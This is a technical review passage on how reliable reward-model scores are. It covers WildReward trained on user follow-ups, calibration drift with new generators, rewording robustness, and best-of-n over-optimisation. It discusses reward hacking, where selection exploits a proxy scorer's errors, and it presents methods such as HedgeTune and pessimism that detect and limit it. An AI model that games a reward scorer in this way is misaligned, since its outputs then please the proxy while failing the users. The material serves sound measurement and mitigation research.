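Follow-up messages contain more detail than a click. Peng and colleagues used them to train WildReward, a reward model with versions of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A language model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. The team dropped the neutral level, which left 186,000 answers labelled from 1 to 4.

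WildReward estimates the chances that an answer's label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these chances, which equals the predicted average label. For example, chances of 90%, 60% and 20% give a score of 2.7.

The WildReward team tested this on 948 answers from conversations kept out of training. About half of the answers had pleased the user, and the test measured whether a reward model scored those answers higher than the rest. This requires scores to track satisfaction across different prompts. WildReward had a significantly higher AUC than the conventional reward models it was compared with, all trained on preference pairs.

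The comparison favours WildReward in some ways. Its training data and the test data were labelled by the same method, so it could have learned that method's biases. The researchers also removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste, and they balanced complaints with clear approval, although complaints outnumber clear approval by 17 to 1 in the raw messages. A live system would have to handle both the taste-based complaints and the imbalance. Still, this is one of the few direct tests of ordinary reward models against users' reactions, and it suggests that preference pairs are not the best training data for predicting those reactions.

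The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward, which learns from real users, predicted Chatbot Arena votes correctly 62.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the best conventional model tested. It did better on a test where style and length are misleading, scoring 69.7% against 62.8% for the best conventional model. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long, wrong answers. Models also performed better when the same number of training examples came from ten times as many users.

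User feedback can easily distort a scorer because users sometimes object when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only 572 labels based on such objections. Without the corrections, the smaller WildReward preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them. But the corrections also introduced a milder bias toward refusals, lowering the model's accuracy on harmless requests, where it should prefer the helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

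### Complaints that a judge can't anticipate

Some complaints reflect a user's particular needs rather than a flaw in the answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of somebody who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The original recipe could be good for most people. A language model classified only 48% of the complaints in the paper's sample as ones that would apply to everybody who asked the same question. A scorer with no information about the user can't be expected to predict the rest.

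For the complaints that did apply to everybody, the researchers had a model revise each answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. The complaints therefore contained information that the models often couldn't infer without them.

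The team then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, without showing it the complaint, to pick the better revision in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Even if some of the other verdicts were ties, a judge that often fails to prefer the corrected answer is a poor guide to what the user wanted.

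These two percentages are uncertain, because people agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a real complaint had been resolved. The check was much more reliable when the team planted errors in good answers. In that test, the judge chose the fixed answer 55% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 81% for Qwen's. The weakness is therefore real, at least for errors that a strong model can't find without help. The study tested LLM judges, not conventional reward models, which could do better or worse.

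### Reward models and reported satisfaction

No published study appears to compare a standard RLHF reward model's scores with the satisfaction users report in a survey. The closest is a Microsoft paper, *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), which tested an open reward model on Bing Copilot conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. It also used three sets of conversations about practical tasks, where annotators had judged the user's satisfaction.

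They concluded that the reward model was not a good proxy for satisfaction. They argue that reward models learn from outside annotators, not from the person in the conversation. That is plausible, but they tested only one small reward model, built on DeBERTa, and had it score whole conversations, which is harder than scoring one answer. A current reward model could do better, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't show that reward models in general are poor proxies for satisfaction.

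General language models can estimate satisfaction fairly well from a full transcript. In Gooding and Grefenstette's study, a prompted model picked the conversation with the higher user rating 70% of the time. A model that used only features such as timing, repetition and changes of topic was right 68% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. In the customer-support study, GPT-4.1's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but they were wrong by at least two points out of five in more than a fifth of the rated conversations. Hong and Potteiger report that the correlation rises to 0.91 without those cases, but removing the largest errors after seeing them would raise almost any scorer's correlation.

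These estimates also draw on the user's replies, such as a thank-you or a question repeated in frustration. A reward model that decides whether to send an answer has to score it before the user reacts. Accuracy on finished conversations is therefore useful for monitoring a service, but it may not carry over to choosing answers.

An operator could test run-time scores directly by recording each score before sending the answer, then asking a random sample of users how satisfied they were. It would need to follow up with users who didn't respond, because those who did may not be representative, which is also a problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. To test best-of-n too, it could sometimes send a randomly chosen draft instead of the top-scoring one and compare the satisfaction ratings.

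## Do scores stay reliable on new tasks and new models?

A test of this kind describes a service only as it was on that day. Later, users may bring new topics or write in another language. The operator may switch to a generator that writes differently, for example by giving longer or more confident answers. Users' standards may also change, so that answers they once accepted disappoint them.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls a change in the prompts "prompt shift" and a change in the answers to the same prompts "response shift". Users' standards can also change while the prompts and answers stay the same. Checks based only on those texts can't detect this, so the operator has to collect new judgements.

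### Why a ranking can survive when a cut-off fails

Suppose the earlier calibration curve (a = −2, b = 0.2) was fitted on one generator's answers. The operator then switches to a generator whose confident style adds 5 points to every score without improving the answers.

| Draft | Score | Predicted chance of being acceptable | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 35% | 17% |
| B | 12 | 60% | 35% |
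| C | 17 | 80% | 60% |
| D | 22 | 92% | 80% |

The drafts are still ranked correctly, so best-of-n returns D. But a system that releases any draft with a predicted acceptance rate of at least 80% now also releases C, which people would accept only 60% of the time. Testing ranking accuracy on this generator's drafts would not reveal this problem.

Roitman gives a similar example, in which the share of bad cases changes. A content filter learns its probabilities when 20% of posts are unsafe, and the share then rises to 35%. Posts with a predicted risk of 80% are now unsafe 90% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 20% are unsafe 35% of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual rates grows from 1 percentage point to 15, while the order of the posts stays the same. The correction adds a constant to the log odds of every prediction:

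new log odds = old log odds + ln(new share / old share) − ln((1 − new share) / (1 − old share))

The constant here is 0.77, and an operator can estimate the new share of unsafe posts from 50 to 200 labelled examples. This correction works only if unsafe posts have become more common but otherwise look the same as before. In the table, changing a from −2 to −3 would fix the curve, but only because the new style adds the same amount to every score. If the style added more to scores on tax questions than on recipes, no single constant would work.

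### New prompts and new wording

An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), tested a reward model on changed prompts and changed answers separately. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the model was right on 72.3% of familiar pairs. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy to 70.3%, and replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it to 65.7%.

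The survey also reports that process reward models trained on easier mathematics lose accuracy on competition problems. One model trained on mathematics worked fairly well in physics and chemistry but much less well in psychology and history. A model trained on easy problems can still help with hard ones, where weighting votes by its scores beat a plain majority vote by 8% to 10%.

Changing the wording of a prompt or answer can reverse a reward model's choice. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to the prompts and answers in the original RewardBench. Some imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typos, and others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks to each side of a text. The changes are meant to preserve which answer is better, so a reliable reward model should still prefer the same one. The table shows results for two reward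 models that the team trained, one in the standard way and one to resist rewording.

| Type of prompt | Standard model, original wording | Standard model, after all changes | Points lost to paraphrasing alone | Resistant model, after all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 69.1% |

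The losses from paraphrasing are a better guide to ordinary use than the totals, which include deliberately misleading changes. Leading public reward models had similar weaknesses. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, every correct answer has its result in a box, while every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score reflected formatting. Some other changes barely affected the ranking but shifted the scores substantially, which would make a fixed cut-off unreliable.

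To make the resistant model, the team added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + 10 × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

The resistant model was 2 to 6 points less accurate than the standard model on the original wording. After the changes, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate, except on safety, which its training data didn't cover.

### A specialist case: counselling

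General benchmarks can be a poor guide to specialist work. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scorers on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured form of counselling. Its benchmark has 13,893 prompts from 118 cases of six sessions each, and the prompts include summaries of earlier sessions. The right answer is the counsellor's reply from the original case, while the wrong answers were written by language models told to include a subtle fault, such as devaluing the client. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs of answers, and their majority vote agreed with the benchmark on 96% of them.

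| Scorer | Right reply against one flawed reply | Right reply against four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as a judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 83.7% | 60.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |

The Llama version of Skywork, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, came 14th of 16. A Qwen3 version with only 0.6 billion parameters did better.

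Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy from one flawed reply to four as a sign that pairwise tests overstate a scorer's ability. But some drop is unavoidable. If the top model's errors were independent, an accuracy of 86.5% on each pair would give only 56% against four flawed replies, and the model scored higher than that. The design also has a weakness, because the right and wrong replies come from different sources and a scorer could gain or lose accuracy by reacting to their style.

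The six scorers examined most closely did better with obvious faults than with gradual harm. On pairs, they averaged 86% when the therapist misbehaved, for example by judging the client, and 79% when the harm came from the treatment's effects, such as a loss of hope.

### New generators

Scores can become unreliable with a new generator even when the prompts stay the same, as with the coding critic that chose worse than chance among Opus's attempts. But calibration can also remain stable as a generator changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the generator's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps, even as the generator's answers changed. The study used a single 1.7-billion-parameter generator and questions with known answers, so the result may not extend to a different model or to open-ended requests.

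An operator therefore has to test each new generator. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a way to do this with few labels. A cheap scorer rates every answer from a reference generator. The operator gets trusted labels for a small share of these answers, typically 5% to 25%, and fits a function f that turns a score into an expected label. A fuller version of f also uses the answer's length, because LLM judges often favour long answers.

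For each new generator, the operator labels another 50 to 200 answers and calculates

error = trusted label − f(score)

The average error is the generator's true average quality minus the predicted average. If it is zero, f gives the right average for this generator. To allow for chance, the operator can divide the average error by its standard error:

t = average error / (standard deviation of the errors / √number of labels)

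A t above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence that f no longer fits. The operator should then refit f on labels from the new generator, or make no claim about the average quality of that generator's answers. Comparisons between generators may still be valid, but only if the errors are too small to change their ranking.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap scorer, and GPT-5 provided the trusted labels, from 0 to 1. They fitted f on answers from Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on four other systems.

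| System tested | Result |
|---|---|
| The same model, with a different random seed | Pass |
| The same model, with a different system prompt | Pass |
| A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B | Pass |
| A system told to write unhelpful answers | Fail, average error −0.31 |

The failure is large. On average, f overestimated the unhelpful answers by almost a third of the scale, although the prompts were the same.

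The study also shows that ranking systems is easier than measuring their quality. Uncalibrated scores put 91% of system pairs in the right order, and calibration raised this to 94%. But the 95% confidence intervals around the uncalibrated averages never contained the true value in 50 runs. After calibration, about 95% of intervals contained it when they accounted for the calibration's own uncertainty. GPT-5 provided the labels, so these results show that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's verdicts, but predicting human satisfaction would require labels from people.

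The calibration can still be slightly off after a pass. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 labels is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. The test would easily detect a bias of 0.31 but would usually miss one of 0.03.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose half of a new generator's answers score above the cut-off, and f overrates those by 0.15 and underrates the rest by 0.15. The average error is zero, so the generator passes, but the released answers are worse than predicted. A system with a cut-off therefore needs a separate check for each range of scores, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest ten ranges.

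The labelled sample also has to match current use. In a separate test on pairs of answers, the first answer won about 51% of the time. Estimates were 0.14 too low when the first answer won 30% of the time in the labelled sample, and 0.14 too high when it won 70% of the time. An older method, which turns scores into yes-or-no verdicts and corrects for their known error rates, had almost no bias in this test. However, when the samples matched, its confidence intervals were about nine times as wide.

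### Sending doubtful cases to a judge

A reward model's average error on a generator's answers can show that it is unreliable for that generator, but not which answers it misjudged. Disagreement between several reward models is one sign that an answer may be misjudged. Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's zero point arbitrary, so the system should compare the models' score gaps between drafts, not their raw scores. Agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right if the models learned the same bias from similar data.

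Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, avoid the problem by using a reward model that reads two answers together and predicts the difference between them. The model also uses its internal representation of the text to estimate how far the pair is from its training examples, which is separate from how close the two answers are in quality. A better judge can't do much when people are evenly split, but it may help when the reward model hasn't learned from similar cases.

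When the estimated distance passes a threshold, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The team compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. RM-Bench, the harder of the two tests, includes many pairs where style is misleading.

| Test | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent | Total time, uncertain pairs sent |
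|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 seconds |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 seconds |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 seconds |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 seconds |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 seconds |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 seconds |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 seconds |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 seconds |

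On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the gain from judging them all, while on RM-Bench, sending 44.1% achieved 69%. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the share of pairs sent understates the share of judging time used.

Xu and colleagues designed the method for use in training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. Sending 18.3% of pairs to the judge during training raised this to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random gave 28.5%. These gains are small for the extra calls to the judge.

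The accuracy results should carry over to choosing between two drafts at run time, because the comparison is the same. The delay matters more at run time because a user is waiting. A knockout among 16 drafts takes 15 comparisons, and referring 40% of them to the judge would mean six calls over up to four rounds. A system could limit the delay by referring only the final comparison. The method also can't show whether a single answer is good enough, because it measures only the difference between two answers.

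The judge must also be more accurate than the reward model on the cases it receives. In *Skill-RM*, the leading Skywork model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench, above R1's 88.1 here, so replacing all its verdicts with R1's would probably lower accuracy. Judges need separate testing on specialist topics. On the counselling benchmark, asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step lowered its accuracy against four flawed replies from 62.7% to 57.8%, while giving it relevant reference material raised it to 65.8%. Where no model is reliable enough, the system can send uncertain cases to people, as Xu and colleagues also suggest.

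### Adapting without new labels

An operator may have plenty of text from a new domain but no human preferences about it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that uses such text to adapt a reward model. DIAL adds a second output layer that learns to tell the old domain from the new one. Training adjusts the rest of the model to make the domains hard to tell apart, while the usual output layer learns from preferences in the old domain. The aim is for the reward model to rely on features common to both domains, such as whether an answer addresses the question, rather than on features of one domain, such as English vocabulary.

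Wu and Choudhury prove a limit on the resulting error:

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + (K/2) × distance between domains

Here K is the fastest rate at which the score can change as the text's representation changes. The distance is the least total movement needed to turn one domain's distribution into the other's. Training is designed to reduce both terms on the right. The proof assumes that the same preferences apply in both domains, so the method can help with new prompts but not when users' standards change.

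The team tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter model. The last column shows what labels from the new domain would have achieved.

| Change | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled safety examples to thousands of others | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
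| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as new labels across languages, but the test was favourable because the foreign-language data were machine translations of English Reddit posts that kept the original preferences. The test therefore couldn't measure whether Korean users, for example, want different answers. On essays, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method did as well. An operator can use adaptation to make a reward model more useful before labels arrive, but still needs some labels to check whether it worked.

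### Checking high scores as well as low ones

Many systems send only low-scoring answers to human reviewers. The reviewers find needless refusals but never see the bad answers the system released. Sending only uncertain cases to a judge leaves a similar gap, because confident mistakes never reach it. Operators should therefore have people check random samples of both high-scoring and low-scoring outputs without seeing the scores.

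For example, a system might release 9,000 answers a day and withhold 1,000. Reviewers check 200 random answers from each group and find that 8 of the released ones are bad and 80 of the withheld ones are acceptable. That suggests the system releases about 360 bad answers and withholds about 400 acceptable ones each day. Checking only the withheld answers would have missed all the bad answers that were released.

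The estimate is rough, since 8 bad answers in 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 8%. The operator also has to weight the groups by their share of all answers. Pooling the 400 checks without weights would give an estimate of 32% bad answers, instead of 9.6%. Labels from uncertain cases also need weighting, because they are not a random sample of the service's answers.

Users' standards change without warning, so operators have to continue some sampling even when the software stays the same. The best reviewers for this are the users, or people who know what those users currently want. When an operator checks many generators and request types, about one sound calibration in twenty will fail a 5% test by chance, so a narrow failure is a reason to collect more labels before changing the curve.

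## What happens when the top score is picked from more and more samples?

Best-of-n creates a distribution shift even when the prompts, the generator and the users' standards stay the same. Reward models learn mostly from ordinary answers, but best-of-n returns unusual ones, and they become more unusual as n grows. The selected answers also tend to be ones that the reward model has overrated.

### The winner's curse

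Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to an auction. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bidder has usually overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Take the normal model used earlier for best-of-n's gain, with each draft's score equal to its true quality plus an independent error, and both averaging zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a draft with a given score:

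expected quality = score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, a draft's expected quality is half its score.

| Drafts | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

As n grows, the top-scoring answer falls further short of its score, but its true quality also rises. So an operator has no reason to reduce n just because returned answers are worse than their scores suggest. Over-optimisation, which many authors call reward hacking, begins only when true quality starts to fall. Independent normal errors can't cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded from the falls they observed that there was also another cause.

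### Why quality can fall

One possible cause is a rare kind of bad answer that the scorer rates above every other answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of this kind and has a quality of −2. For the rest, the score equals the quality, which is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Drafts | Chance that at least one is the overrated kind | Expected quality of the winner |
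|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.02 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.71 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.07 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.74 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | −0.12 |

This scorer is almost perfect on ordinary answers, and a test on a few hundred random drafts would probably miss the fault. But best-of-n with 1,024 drafts triggers it on most prompts.

Quality can also fall without a distinct kind of bad answer, if extreme errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 drafts. In most of the simulations, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error. The selected draft's quality rose steadily with n when errors were normally distributed, but it could fall back towards zero when errors were heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values were much more common. With the most extreme distribution, selection never produced a significant gain.

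If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, an answer with a very high score is usually good, though somewhat overrated. Heavy-tailed errors can be so large that most very high scores go to ordinary answers.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the most severe form of this problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, while training with a KL penalty may not. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, whereas training can make an extremely rare answer vastly more likely. The paper's limit on the reward under best-of-n grows only as a power of ln n, but quality can still decline while the reward stays within that limit.

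### The founding experiment

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true quality of the winners at many values of n, and human ratings would be very expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and used the rest for testing. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator wrote the drafts, each proxy picked winners, and the gold model scored the winners.

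As n increased, the gold score first rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve with

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain in gold score over a single draft, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the generator. α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The team chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 drafts, then used it to accurately predict results with up to 60,000.

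The peak is where the slope of R is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β)

The gain at that point is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 gives about 147 drafts.

| Drafts | Gain if β = 0.25 | Gain if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 147 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

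With the smaller β, 16 drafts give 90% of the best possible gain. With the larger β, the gain peaks at about six drafts, and 147 drafts are no better than one. An operator who doesn't know β therefore loses little by choosing 16 drafts but could lose the whole gain by choosing 147.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies gave better results. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat guessing. Using four times as much new data improved results, but training four times on the same data was no better than training once. The size of the generator mattered less for over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers than a smaller one and gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

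These results show how a small proxy reward model fails to copy a larger gold model of the same general design. People's preferences are less consistent than a gold model's and may be harder for a proxy to learn, so the shape of the curve is more likely to hold for human preferences than its exact coefficients are.

### How much the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a limit that includes it:

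gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and p is the share of known answers that are relevant to a new prompt. This share is a simple way to represent how well the data generalise.

The part of the limit with K is the bound Mroueh derived for scores, now applied to true quality. The other part, with M, comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a system can't do better than choose the best of those 2pM. If quality is normally distributed, the best of them is on average at most √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

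If 1% of known answers are relevant to a new prompt, increasing the data tenfold, from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises the data limit by only 17%, from 3.6 standard deviations to 4.2.

Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL divergence, K, near ln(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A lower value wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1 when n is large, so n can grow roughly in proportion to M. But nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the gain that the paper proves achievable depends on √M, while the upper limit depends on M. The advice is therefore more useful for adjusting an n that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

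The team tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, the team generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

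The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks each formula explained for the smallest proxy.

| The peak grows in line with | Share explained, clean labels | Share explained, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| ln M | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| √M | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| M | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For this proxy, they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. The predicted formula did fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. About a third of the noisy labels differed from the clean ones.

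The fits concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so they support the limit on gains better than the advice on choosing n. The theory also assumes normally distributed quality, but the gold scores for the four prompts the team examined were skewed towards low values. Nobody has yet tested the formula on human preferences.

### One turning point, under a condition

Khalaf and colleagues prove that as n grows, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They rank the generator's answers by score, giving each a position u between 0 and 1, and consider how average quality changes along this ranking. The two ends of the ranking determine which of the four cases applies.

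| Quality as scores rise, lowest-ranked answers | Quality as scores rise, highest-ranked answers | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Quality keeps rising |
| Improves | Worsens | Quality rises, then falls |
| Worsens | Improves | Quality falls, then rises |
| Worsens | Worsens | Quality falls from the start |

The second case is reward hacking, and Khalaf and colleagues call the third "reward grokking". In their example of reward hacking, an answer's quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is the share of answers it outscores. Quality is highest for answers that outscore 92% of the others and zero for the very top answer. On a scale where the best possible quality is 1, a single answer averages 0.19. Picking the top-scoring answer from 12 or 13 raises the average to its peak of 0.68, but the average falls to 0.37 with 64 answers and 0.03 with 1,000.

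The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, but the paper states it too broadly, for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose an answer is good if its score is in the top 0.1% or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 40% of the time with one draft, 61% with 3, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the success rate rises, falls and rises again. An operator who finds a peak therefore can't be sure it is the only one, although generating 1,000 drafts to reach a second peak would rarely be worthwhile.

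Trained reward models produced several of these shapes. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, then had them choose among up to 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Reward hacking was worse when they flipped a quarter of the training labels or used less data. In some runs, quality fell as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, so the best policy was to ignore the scores. In others, quality fell or stayed flat at first and rose only with many answers.

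### Tuning n on labelled answers

HedgeTune, from the same paper, looks for the peak directly. An operator collects a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and ratings of true quality. The method converts the scores to ranks, estimates the average quality at each rank, and solves

∫ quality(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, for u from 0 to 1

The left side is the rate at which expected quality changes as n increases. In the example with u¹²(1 − u), the solution is about 12.5, which matches the peak at 12 or 13 drafts. HedgeTune can also tune the average number of drafts in best-of-Poisson, or the temperature of soft best-of-n, which favors high-scoring drafts without always picking the top one.

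The team tested tuning on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. It altered the scores so that they matched true quality except among the top 5%, where better summaries got lower scores. From about 50 drafts onwards, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature gave roughly 10% higher expected quality than ordinary best-of-n. With trained proxies, soft best-of-n could match the highest quality the other two methods reached. The protection against over-optimisation evidently comes from the quality ratings, since best-of-Poisson also over-optimises when it uses too many drafts.

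Those ratings have to cover the answers that best-of-n would return. On average, the best of 64 drafts scores higher than about 98.5% of the generator's answers, so only about 15 of 1,000 randomly sampled answers score that high. Operators can rate extra high-scoring answers, as long as they weight them correctly. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model or an LLM judge could provide the ratings, but tuning n would then not protect against mistakes that the stronger model shares with the original reward model.

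### Discounting suspicious scores

Other methods try to make large values of n safe without any ratings. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, first prove that no selection method can fully overcome a faulty scorer. For any method, there is a case where the returned answer falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × average squared error of the score)

C measures how rare the target answers are. If the target is a random answer from the best 1/16 of the generator's output, C is 16, and if it is from the best 1/400, C is 400. The same score error leads to a larger shortfall when the target answers are rarer. With a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.1 when C is 16 and at least 0.5 when C is 400.

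Their method applies pessimism, which means trusting a score less where the scorer has had little evidence. It limits chi-squared divergence, which penalises large increases in any answer's probability more heavily than KL divergence does. An answer's probability then rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. Generating more drafts helps the system approximate this distribution but doesn't push it towards more extreme scores.

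The pessimistic method needs no new labels, but an operator must choose how strict to make it. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't fall. But it seldom beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n, as two later papers that share an author with this one point out. It mainly protects operators who can't tune n from that decline in accuracy.

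One of those papers, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applies pessimism to each answer separately. The method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers by the generator. The network predicts unusual answers less accurately, so its error serves as a warning:

adjusted score = score − λ × prediction error

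Training requires only prompts and the generator's own answers. Scoring an answer takes about twice as much computation as before, some of it in parallel. A very accurate predictor works less well because it also predicts unusual answers well, and so stops detecting them.

Yu and colleagues tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and an older open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K. Each cell in the table gives accuracy at the best n, followed by accuracy at 512 drafts.

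| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution nearly eliminated the fall and also raised the peak. On the two harder sets, the best method was to pick the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. Using the reward model made results worse there, so replacing it might help more than correcting it.

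Some of the gain may come from formatting. In an example from the paper, the reward model favoured a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format, while caution favoured a short, correct one that did. A simple format check could have rejected the first answer. Penalising unusual answers could also hurt creative writing, where users may want originality. Yu and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks.

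### Combining several scorers

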